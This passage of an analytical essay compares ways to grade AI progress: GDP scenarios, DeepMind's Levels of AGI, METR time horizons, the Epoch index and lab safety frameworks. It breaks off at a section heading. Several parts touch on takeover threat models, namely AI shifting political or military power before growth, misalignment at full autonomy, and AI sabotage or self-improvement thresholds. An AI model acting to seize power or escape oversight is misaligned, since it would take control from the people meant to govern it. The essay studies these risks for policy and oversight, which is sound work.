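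When the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, total output is 1 / Σ(ωᵢ/xᵢ), where ωᵢ is a task's initial share of spending, xᵢ is its output, and both outputs are multiples of their starting levels. If AI raises output tenfold on tasks that make up half of spending and the other half stays the same, total output becomes 1 / (0.5/10 + 0.5/1) ≈ 1.82 times what it was. Even unlimited output on the first half would at most double the total. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) gives these "weak links" as a large part of why economists expect slower growth than AI researchers do. Workers can move from the first half to the second and relieve the shortage there, and much of the model concerns how quickly they do so.

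In the model, AI affects only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work), which employ about 62% of workers. Five inputs describe what AI does in each scenario, and two more describe frictions in the labour market.

| Input for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach: share of the economy's tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Diffusion: share of those tasks' instances done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
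| Productivity gain on each of those instances | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Automation: share of those instances that AI does without a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for people per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Friction: how well a job search works outside one's old group of occupations, compared with inside it | 17% | 8% | 4% |
| Friction: share of their missing jobs that growing occupations advertise each month | 10% | 25% | 50% |

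The share of tasks done with AI is reach times diffusion, which in the substantial scenario is 0.30 × 0.40 = 12%. Multiplying this share by the productivity gain (0.45 in logarithms) and labour's 60% share of income gives 0.032, so the economy produces about 3% more from the same labour and capital.

Automation has little effect on that 3%, but it changes who receives the money. When AI takes over an instance completely, the whole wage for it goes to the owners of capital, even if the switch saved very little. Automation also raises demand for capital. In the substantial scenario, the capital stock ends up 13.8% larger than it would be without AI, which accounts for roughly 5.5 percentage points of an 8.3% gain in GDP.

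The two frictions determine how many people are out of work in the meantime. A software engineer who loses a job cannot become a nurse the next month, and the first friction makes such moves harder in the more extreme scenarios. The second friction is weaker in the extreme scenario than in the modest one, because growing occupations advertise jobs faster. Pay in cognitive occupations also adjusts slowly, at the same speed in every scenario, so firms lay off some workers they would have kept at a lower wage.

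### The results for 2030

| Outcome at the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks done with AI | – | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
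| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Pay in cognitive occupations compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay in other occupations compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

Explanations of these numbers for the public again use historical comparisons. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a web page that accompanies the paper, likens the modest scenario to the internet and places the substantial one above the internet and the railroad. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* compares the substantial scenario to the internet and electricity arriving at once. Both treat the extreme scenario as unprecedented.

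Anthropic's page correctly gives the doubling time in the extreme scenario as 4.5 years. The paper measures growth as a change in logarithms, so the calculation is ln 2 / 0.154. For income per person, the paper gives a doubling time of five years. Allowing for a labour force that grows by 0.33% a year, the figure is about 4.6 years, so "five" is a generous rounding.

A logarithmic change of 15.4% equals ordinary growth of about 16.6% a year. This is just over half of Davidson's threshold and also below Cotra's, and it applies to only one country, although growth in the scenario is still rising in 2030. The scenario also falls short on the share of work, because AI performs 30% of the economy's tasks and fully automates 90% of those, replacing people in about 27% of all tasks. Only its reach, at 50%, matches Gruetzemacher and colleagues' figure. Korinek and colleagues call the AI in this scenario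 transformative, but it would not meet most of the older economic thresholds.

The paper also gives only one GDP gain for each of the three scenarios and no boundaries between them, so it is unclear whether a gain of 4% counts as modest or substantial. Since each gain is four or five times the one before, the geometric means of adjacent gains would be reasonable boundaries, at √(1.6 × 8.3) ≈ 3.6% and √(8.3 × 32.4) ≈ 16.4%.

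### What American adults expect

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026 through the polling company Morning Consult. They asked when AI would match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, from writing routine business emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. They also asked how widely people would use AI for the tasks it could do, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation.

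The median answers were that AI would manage six of the eight tasks by 2030, that people would use it for 40% of what it could do, and that a displaced worker would need about eight months to find a new job. Views varied widely, with 39% expecting AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 and 40% saying it never would.

Korinek and colleagues calculated the GDP results by putting each person's survey answers into the model, as nobody in the survey forecast GDP directly. They could do this for only 3,259 people, partly because the questionnaire had asked a randomly chosen group about 2027 instead of 2030. The median result was a GDP gain of 8.6%, close to the substantial scenario. (Anthropic's page gives 10%.) The middle half of the results ran from 3% to 19%, which would cover parts of all three levels if the boundaries were at 3.6% and 16.4%.

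The median depends heavily on how the researchers converted eight tasks into a share of all work. They counted six of the eight tasks as 71% of cognitive work. But when employed people were asked about their own working hours, the median cognitive worker expected AI to be able to do only 27% of them by 2030. Using 27% instead would lower the share of the economy's tasks that AI could do from 44% to about 17% (0.27 × 0.62), which is below even the modest scenario. People may well underestimate how much of their own job AI could do. Still, the survey is weak evidence that the public expects substantial change, because an estimate based on the question about working hours would have been much lower.

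### The same GDP gain with different results for workers

Similar GDP gains can come with very different outcomes for workers. To test their assumptions, Korinek and colleagues reran the extreme scenario, varying how quickly pay in cognitive occupations adjusted. GDP varied fairly little, ending 29% to 37% above the path without AI. Unemployment among cognitive workers ranged from 24.0% when pay adjusted very slowly to 2.6% when it adjusted at once, but with instant adjustment their pay fell 42% below the path without AI.

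The supply of capital matters as much. In the extreme scenario, the average wage ends up 9.2% lower than without AI if businesses can add capital only with difficulty, and 30.1% higher if they can add any amount at an unchanged cost. GDP is much higher than without AI in both cases (by 21.3% and 43.3%), so both would count as very large changes on a scale based on GDP, even though the average worker loses in the first and gains in the second. In the main version of the scenario, GDP is 32.4% higher than without AI, and labour receives 45.2% of it. That equals about 60% of GDP without AI, which is almost exactly what labour would have received anyway, so owners of capital collect essentially the entire gain.

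Labour's share of income would be a useful second indicator if everyone defined it the same way. The model starts from a conventional 60%, while Axios reported a record low of 53% for the second quarter of 2026. The two figures probably reflect different ways of counting income, so comparing them directly could wrongly suggest that the United States had already passed the substantial scenario, in which labour's share is 56.1%.

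### What the scenarios leave out

Korinek and colleagues say their scenarios are not predictions and attach no probabilities to them. This makes the paper hard to score as a forecast, although people could later check its inputs, such as diffusion and the productivity gain per task.

AI's contribution to GDP is hard to check because nobody can observe how the economy would have grown without AI. In the modest scenario, AI adds 0.4 percentage points to growth in the final year, which an ordinary boom or recession could easily hide. The scenarios also differ little through 2027. Growth of 15% would be unmistakable, since the best year of the 1990s dot-com boom reached 4.7%. A GDP scale is therefore more reliable at higher levels.

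The model does not include rapid advances in robotics, which is largely why it stops at 2030. Capable robots could automate much of the physical work that limits growth in the extreme scenario, so that scenario is not an upper limit. The model also leaves out catastrophic risks, financial crises, and the possibility that layoffs reduce spending and cause further layoffs. It includes only a small boost to research, without the feedback in which better AI speeds up its own improvement. It also omits household uses of AI, such as learning mathematics or planning a holiday, which may benefit people a lot without adding much to GDP.

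According to Anthropic, some economists who read an early draft felt that the extreme scenario was really a thought experiment, while others felt that the modest one understated what the data already show. Anthropic says the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself, along with rapid adoption. An unlikely scenario would be a poor central forecast, but a scale needs a level for unlikely outcomes too. The objection to the modest scenario is a bigger problem for using the three scenarios as levels, because if the economy has already passed the lowest level, only two are left to separate all the outcomes still to come.

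Some reviewers also questioned whether the occupations most exposed to AI will shrink at all. The answer depends partly on σ, because customers buy more of a task when AI makes it cheaper. With σ at 0.5, the extra demand absorbs only about half the labour that AI saves on tasks where it assists a worker. With σ above 1, it would absorb more labour than AI saves, so employment in assisted work could grow. Published estimates of σ fall on both sides of 1, so the model's job losses are less certain than its precise figures make them look.

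### What GDP statistics miss

GDP can also understate what AI does within the economy. *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) notes that OpenAI had about 15.5 million standard subscribers in 2025 and an estimated 400 million weekly users, so fewer than 4% were paying for the standard service. Household consumption statistics largely miss what everyone else gained. AI services can also improve greatly without a change in price, and unless statisticians adjust for quality, they record no increase in output.

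Changes in how businesses work are harder still to see. Coyle and Poquiz imagine national accounts from when steam engines arrived. The tables would have shown factories buying more engines and selling more cotton, but not the factory system itself. To see that, a statistician would have had to count factories and urban textile workers.

The comparison across centuries has a similar weakness. Economists weight goods by their prices when adding them up, so a good that becomes nearly free counts for very little. Lighting a room at night was once expensive and now costs almost nothing, but GDP captures only a small part of the benefit.

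### War, politics and power

The most serious objection to a GDP scale is that AI could change who holds power before it changes how much the world produces, and better statistics would not answer this objection. Kokotajlo is mainly concerned with the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. He thinks there is a good chance this would come years before growth accelerates, but allows that it could come later.

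Kokotajlo gives several reasons why AI could shift the balance of power before it adds much to GDP. The skills needed to win in politics or war may be easier to develop than those needed to speed up the whole economy. AI has to be cheaper than human workers to replace them throughout the economy, but a single system that costs a million dollars a day could still be worth it to a political faction. Growth also takes time, because firms have to design products and build factories, whereas Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. Finally, rival governments might keep their best AI to themselves, which would limit its effect on GDP.

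His historical example is European conquest. By 1700, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans. But the Industrial Revolution is usually dated from around 1760, and world growth did not pick up much until around 1850. Someone grading the world of 1700 by economic growth would have found little unusual, although millions of people had lost control of their own societies.

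A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* replied that growth was already speeding up by 1700. The commenter gave world population growth as 0.18% a year in the period before 1700 and 0.41% a year from then until 1820. Kokotajlo agreed that the GDP of the most advanced countries is a better measure than world GDP, but thought that most of his argument survived. That seems right, because even a growth measure that sped up at exactly the right time would add up output without regard to who controls it, so it could not have distinguished conquest from trade.

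GDP can also mislead by understating what AI tools can do. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* considers a world with very strong AI tools in which governments prevent them from changing housing or medicine. Growth might stay slow there, and a low grade for economic impact would be accurate, but it would be a poor guide to what the same tools could do in an area that governments did not restrict, such as espionage.

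One response is to look at the structure of the economy as well as its size. In *Transformative AI*, slides for a lecture at the Bank of England, Korinek (2026) divides economic history by what was scarce. Land limited growth in the Malthusian age and labour limited it in the industrial age, but in an age of AI, machines could reproduce labour too. Korinek and Patrick McKelvey have also worked on separate accounts for the "AI economy", which they define as all AI-related activity. Such accounts could show very fast growth among AI producers while national GDP barely moved. They would not register a coup or a new weapon, so a scale meant to cover such developments needs other indicators.

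Economists sometimes define transformative AI by its capabilities rather than its economic effects. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek describe a 2025 conference where they asked participants to assume that a powerful technology already existed, such as a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning millions of AI systems that match or exceed the world's best minds in almost every cognitive field. The participants then worked out what such systems might do to wages, taxes and markets. In one of the resulting papers, Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argue that AI could make central planning more efficient than markets and warn that this could concentrate power. GDP might well rise in such an economy even as most people lost their influence over it.

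## Levels defined by what AI systems can do

The participants at that conference assumed a set of abilities because nobody could yet observe the effects. Capability scales rest on the same reasoning. A tester can give a model a set of tasks before its release and have results within a few weeks, long before its effects on society appear. A company can use those results to decide whether to release the model, whereas the national accounts would reflect its economic effects only after release.

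Capability scales also avoid some of the problems with GDP. Testers can use them to grade individual models, including any that a government keeps to itself, if they have access to them.

### Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

The best-known capability scale comes from Google DeepMind. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, reviewed nine definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and related ideas, and drew six principles from them. One of the group was Allan Dafoe, who had earlier defined transformative AI by its effects. The principles point the other way:

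1. Judge capabilities, not processes. An AGI need not think as people do or be conscious.
2. Require both generality and performance. A chatbot that attempts everything but is often wrong falls short.
3. Test cognitive and metacognitive tasks, not physical ones. Metacognitive abilities include learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help.
4. Judge potential, not deployment. A system qualifies if it could do the work, even if law or custom keeps it from doing so.
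5. Use tasks that resemble real ones people value, even if they are hard to score automatically.
6. Describe a path with several levels, as the car industry does for self-driving vehicles, not a single endpoint.

Rating a system by its potential can conflict with using realistic tasks. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert, but thought it might be only Competent in practice, because most people couldn't write prompts that produced its best images.

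Their grid classifies AI systems by performance and generality. A narrow system does a clearly defined task or set of tasks, and a general one does a wide range of non-physical tasks.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
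| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet (artificial superintelligence) |

The September 2025 revision renamed Level 4, previously "Virtuoso". Its ratings of general systems are still from September 2023, so the last column does not cover the models of 2026.

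From Level 2 upwards, the percentiles refer to adults who already have the skill in question. A system's English writing, for example, is compared only with that of people fluent in English. The same percentile can therefore require far more skill on one task than on another, since the median surgeon has had far more training than the median letter-writer. The gaps between levels also differ in size. If skill follows a normal distribution, moving from Competent (the median) to Expert (the 90th percentile) takes a gain of 1.28 standard deviations, while moving from Expert to Exceptional (the 99th percentile) takes 1.05.

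A general system's grade is the level it reaches on most tasks. The chatbots of 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple programming but Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics. Morris and colleagues think Competent AGI fits most older definitions of AGI. They match Exceptional AGI to the definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires systems to outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

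### A separate scale for autonomy

Morris and colleagues grade autonomy separately from capability because a capable system does not have to act on its own. For each level of autonomy, they list the capability levels at which it is likely to become practical and the risks it may bring.

| Autonomy level | Who does what | Likely from | Example risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | A person does everything | – | Those that exist already |
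| 1: Tool | A person controls the task and automates minor parts | Competent Narrow AI | Loss of skills, disruption of established industries |
| 2: Consultant | AI does substantial work, but only when asked | Expert Narrow AI, Emerging AGI | Over-trust, radicalisation, targeted manipulation |
| 3: Collaborator | People and AI work as equals and coordinate their goals | Expert Narrow AI, Competent AGI | Treating AI as a person, rapid social change |
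| 4: Expert | AI leads, and a person guides it or does sub-tasks | Expert AGI | Mass job loss, widespread ennui, a decline in humans' sense of being exceptional |
| 5: Agent | AI acts with full autonomy | Exceptional AGI, artificial superintelligence | Misalignment (AI pursuing goals its users did not intend), concentration of power |

Greater capability makes more of these arrangements possible, but people still choose among them. For example, a school might ban AI from an exam no matter how capable the AI becomes. Reporting autonomy separately matters for risk because the same model can be fairly harmless as a consultant but dangerous as an agent with access to a bank's computers.

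The table ties full autonomy to a very high level of ability. But companies have sold agents that carry out long tasks unsupervised even though they are still worse than skilled employees at ordinary office work. The risks in the bottom row could therefore begin before AI reaches that level of ability.

### OpenAI's stages and the OECD's indicators

Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had shown its staff a single list of five stages: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organisations. Reasoners solve basic problems as well as someone with a doctorate but no tools. Agents can spend days acting for a user, innovators help invent things, and a system at the final stage could do the work of a whole organisation.

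The names are easy to remember, but they mix what a system can do with how independently it works, which Morris and colleagues keep separate. The list also came without percentiles or tests. OpenAI's 2026 model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Astra has helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. That sounds like an innovator's work, but it doesn't establish that Astra can work unsupervised for days as an agent.

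In its AI Capability Indicators, published in 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, rates AI on nine separate five-level scales instead of giving a single grade. The scales cover language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, metacognition and critical thinking, knowledge and memory, vision, physical manipulation, and robotic intelligence. The OECD rated the leading systems of late 2024 at level 2 or 3 on every scale. Employers can use such a profile to see which abilities are missing, and it includes physical skills, which the Levels of AGI leave out. But readers can't use it to determine which of two systems is more advanced overall unless one scores at least as high as the other on all nine scales.

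### The forecasting panel's definition of AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel needed a definition that its members could forecast, and it chose a demanding one. A commercially available system must exceed the 2025 performance of human professionals at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation. Running the system must cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

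The performance bar is the same as for Expert AGI, but the word "every" makes the test much harder, since a system that passed in 99 occupations out of 100 would fail. Morris and colleagues left open whether the people in the comparison may use AI tools of their own. Fixing human performance at its 2025 level settles this and keeps the standard from rising as professionals adopt better AI.

The cost limit allows a system to cost $500 for work that a professional would do for $100. Few employers would pay that much unless they needed the work urgently or couldn't find anyone to do it, so AGI in this sense could exist for a while without displacing many people. Karnofsky's jobs test is stricter because it requires the system to cost roughly the same as employing people.

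In spring 2026, the panel forecast when more than half of its own members would agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050. Together, these answers imply about a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), a rough figure because it combines medians from different questions. The institute's footnote describes AGI differently, as a system that beats the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is closer to Superhuman than to Expert, and panelists who had it in mind would presumably have forecast a later date.

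### How testers measure a time horizon

None of these scales comes with a ready-made test. Morris and colleagues declined to propose one because choosing the tasks is complex. Researchers instead track progress with measures such as the task time horizon, from the nonprofit evaluator METR. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task it is expected to complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The model is typically several times faster on the tasks it completes.

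METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For some tasks it relies on estimates instead. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve, which amounts to

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours. Then *k* is about 0.83, and the curve implies 95% success only on tasks of up to about 27 minutes and 99% success on tasks of up to about 4 minutes. METR does not report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks. Still, the example shows how much a headline number depends on the reliability a user needs.

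Horizons have grown quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at about five hours and that of its successor, released two and a half months later, at about twelve. In May, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. By November, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models including GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon was doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold each year.

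When AI ability is measured as a time horizon, equal multiples of time do not represent equal gains. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

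The growth rate of METR's time horizon is more trustworthy than the horizon itself. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Errors of that size would make a single boundary at, say, 40 hours hard to apply.

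### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines tests

The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single index of general capability. Each benchmark has its own S-shaped curve that gives the expected score for a model at any point on the index. The index lets researchers compare models from different years, even when an old test is too easy for the newer model.

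On an imaginary benchmark where models at 150 on the index score 50% and models at 160 score 88%, a model at 169 would be expected to score about 98% and a model at 174 about 99%. The benchmark easily separates models at 150 from those at 160, but it is nearly useless for comparing today's best models, so the index has to rely on harder benchmarks.

Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174 and GPT-6 Astra 169. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched the record a week later. The scale has no natural zero, so a score of 174 does not mean 3% more ability than 169. The gaps between scores give more information than a ranking, but they depend on the curves Epoch AI assumes. Epoch AI also sometimes revises scores, and had earlier estimated GPT-6 Astra's at 166.

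Neither measure has official cut-offs for the Levels of AGI, so anyone who wants to convert 174 points or a one-week horizon into "Competent" or "Expert" must choose their own.

### One system at several levels

A single number also doesn't show how much a model's ability varies by subject. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee broke down the earlier estimate of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and found 170 for mathematics but 164 for software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 for software engineering, so which of the two models ranks higher depends on the subject.

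Much larger gaps appear when tests use ordinary work instead of self-contained problems. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for employees, including the two at the top of its index. On the Remote Labor Index, a set of complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, the best success rate in October 2025 was 2.5%. Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1% by July 2026, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026).

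*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons estimated from benchmarks with figures from inside AI companies. At 80% success, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. An eight-hour horizon on benchmarks would correspond to about 15 minutes of real work at OpenAI. The ratios are rough because Naam converted the benchmark horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, but METR also expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. METR's human testers resemble new hires or freelancers who don't know the project, whereas most employees have months of context.

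The level assigned to a system with uneven abilities depends on the rule for combining them. For example, a system might be Superhuman at two of ten equally important tasks, Exceptional at two, Expert at two, Competent at two and Emerging at two. It is at least Expert at six tasks, so it counts as an Expert AGI if "most" tasks means more than half. If the threshold is 80% of tasks, it is Competent, and if the threshold is 90%, it is only Emerging.

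Morris and colleagues leave this choice open. They define a level by performance on "most" tasks, but elsewhere expect the required share to be very high, though probably below 100%. In the example, this difference changes the rating by two levels. They recommend that developers publish the full mixture of levels for each model, which seems wiser than arguing over one grade. Ethan Mollick, a management professor, made a similar compromise when he called Claude Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI" (reported in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*).

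### When models outgrow the tests

A test saturates when the best models get nearly everything right, so their scores no longer show which is better. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath mathematics problems, 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, and 100% on ExploitBench, which leaves almost no room for a better model to score higher.

METR ran into the same problem in early 2026. It had few tasks left that the newest models couldn't do, so its twelve-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Small choices in the analysis began to matter more. In March, METR (2026) explained that correcting one modelling mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on older models. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

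Longer tasks are an obvious remedy, but they take a lot of human time, since a reliable average for a week-long task requires several people to spend about a week each on it. METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

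Open-ended work has no answer key, so people have to judge it. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year before. Such judgments are better evidence of useful research ability than another perfect score in mathematics would be, but they depend on the judges and are hard to plot on a curve.

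Morris and colleagues anticipated part of this. They wanted a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks, because nobody can list everything a general system might do. New tasks keep the test hard, but they also mean that later models take a somewhat different test from earlier ones.

### What capability levels claim about society

Morris and colleagues grade AI systems by their potential, but they also predict some effects. They suggest that Competent AGI may bring rapid social change. At the Expert level, they expect job losses as AI becomes able to replace people in more industries, but also fewer accidents caused by AI performing tasks incorrectly. They place many existential risks at the Exceptional and Superhuman levels, and expect the risks below Expert to come more from how people use AI. Moving quickly between levels could itself be dangerous if regulation or diplomacy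 can't keep up.

These are informed guesses that the tests can't confirm. Neither a time horizon nor the Epoch Capabilities Index measures how many firms will use a model, who will control it, or what will happen to people whose work it takes over. Finding out whether more capable AI reliably has larger effects requires evidence from outside the tests.

The order in which a system gains its skills may matter as much as its overall level. Morris and colleagues give the example of a system that becomes strong at chemical engineering before it becomes strong at ethical reasoning, which an average would hide. They suggest including questions matched to Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, which link dangerous capabilities to the precautions a developer should take.

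## Levels defined by the safeguards or policies they trigger

There is a good case for building every scale as Anthropic built its AI Safety Levels, by starting with the actions required and defining levels to match. A boundary between levels 2 and 3 is of no use to a government that would act the same way at both, however well it fits the history of electricity. The government does need a boundary wherever its actions would change, even if the technology improves smoothly through that point.

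Starting from decisions also suggests where to put the boundary. A safeguard is worthwhile once the probability of the harm it prevents, multiplied by the size of that harm, exceeds the safeguard's cost. If a company could prevent a $50 billion disaster by spending $100 million on security, the spending would make sense once the chance of disaster passed 0.2% ($100 million / $50 billion). If the same protection cost $1 billion, the boundary would move to 2%. This approach requires rough agreement on the probability, but not on whether the model counts as artificial general intelligence, though agreeing on the probability may be just as hard.

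### From measurement to duty

A trigger needs a measurement, a threshold, a margin for error, a duty that begins at the threshold, and somebody to enforce it. The margin can be large. A regulator might want strict security in place before any model reaches a time horizon of 40 hours, but test models only every three months. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, a model could improve about 1.8-fold between tests. If errors in the human completion times could also make the measured horizon too low by a factor of 2.3, the regulator has to require strict security at a measured horizon of 40 / (1.8 × 2.3), or about 10 hours, and companies would have to pay for it on models that measure only a quarter of the 40-hour limit.

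Anthropic's early policy had a margin of this kind, a sixfold buffer between the models the company tested and those it thought might be dangerous. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records in its changelog that the company dropped the figure in 2024 because the science of testing was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. Anthropic instead required a positive argument that a model was far enough from the threshold.

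Developers can also allow for error by acting when nobody can show that a model is safe. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert judgment.

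Enforcement is the weakest part of most voluntary schemes. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on each risk assessment, then send it to the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Staff can report violations anonymously. An outside firm checks about once a year whether the company followed its procedures, but does not assess whether its decisions were right.

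### Three laboratory frameworks

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve developers' policies, all of which set capability thresholds at which a model would pose severe risks without new safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind arrange their thresholds differently.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) |
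|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated research and misalignment |
| Levels | A separate threshold for each hazard, two for weapons | High and Critical for each hazard | Critical Capability Levels, plus Tracked Capability Levels for some hazards |
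| Main duties | Planned safeguards for each threshold, a public risk report every three to six months | At High, safeguards before release; at Critical, safeguards during development too | Security to match the level, and a documented safety argument before release |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a High capability as one that makes existing ways of causing severe harm easier, and a Critical capability as one that creates new ways. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. These are large societal effects, but the framework covers only the few ways of causing them that OpenAI tracks.

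All three companies watch for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's threshold is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress runs at double its normal rate for reasons that plausibly include automation. Doubling means fitting two years of progress into one, so if a normal year makes training nine times more effective, a doubled year makes it 81 times more effective (9 × 9). OpenAI's Critical level requires either a superhuman research agent or a pace, sustained for several months, at which a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Research that ran three times faster than normal would therefore meet Anthropic's test of pace but not OpenAI's.

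Anthropic narrowed its test in July 2026. If progress would have slowed by half without AI tools but stayed constant with them, AI would have doubled the rate of progress. Anthropic would still not count the threshold as met, because a constant rate gives little reason to expect a runaway acceleration. The revision makes sense for a company watching for AI that improves itself, but a measure of AI's total effect on research would include the doubling.

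### What the companies have revised

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, was the closest to a true graded scale. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. In 2024 the company stopped applying the levels to models and used them only for sets of safeguards. The next year it dropped a promise to define each level before reaching the one below, explaining that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". For example, a model might be dangerous in biology but harmless in everything else.

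Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite went further, replacing lists of required controls for future models with a description of the safety argument a developer should be able to make. It also separated what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow the recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if one careful company stops while others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace.

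That could well happen, but it weakens the trigger. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risks, if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model. It makes a related promise that applies when all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards. The company admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition is met. Outsiders would also find it hard to check whether Anthropic is keeping promises that depend on a rival's unpublished research.

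OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, had four grades for each hazard. The second version removed the lowest two, Low and Medium, which carried few duties, much as the decision-based argument recommends. The second version also stopped tracking persuasion. Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) added a critical level for harmful manipulation. A very persuasive model could therefore cross a threshold at Google DeepMind but not at OpenAI, which had no relevant threshold. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the April 2026 update, welcomed the new tracked levels but criticised the framework's continued reliance on internal judgment.

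### A threshold that Anthropic met by forecast

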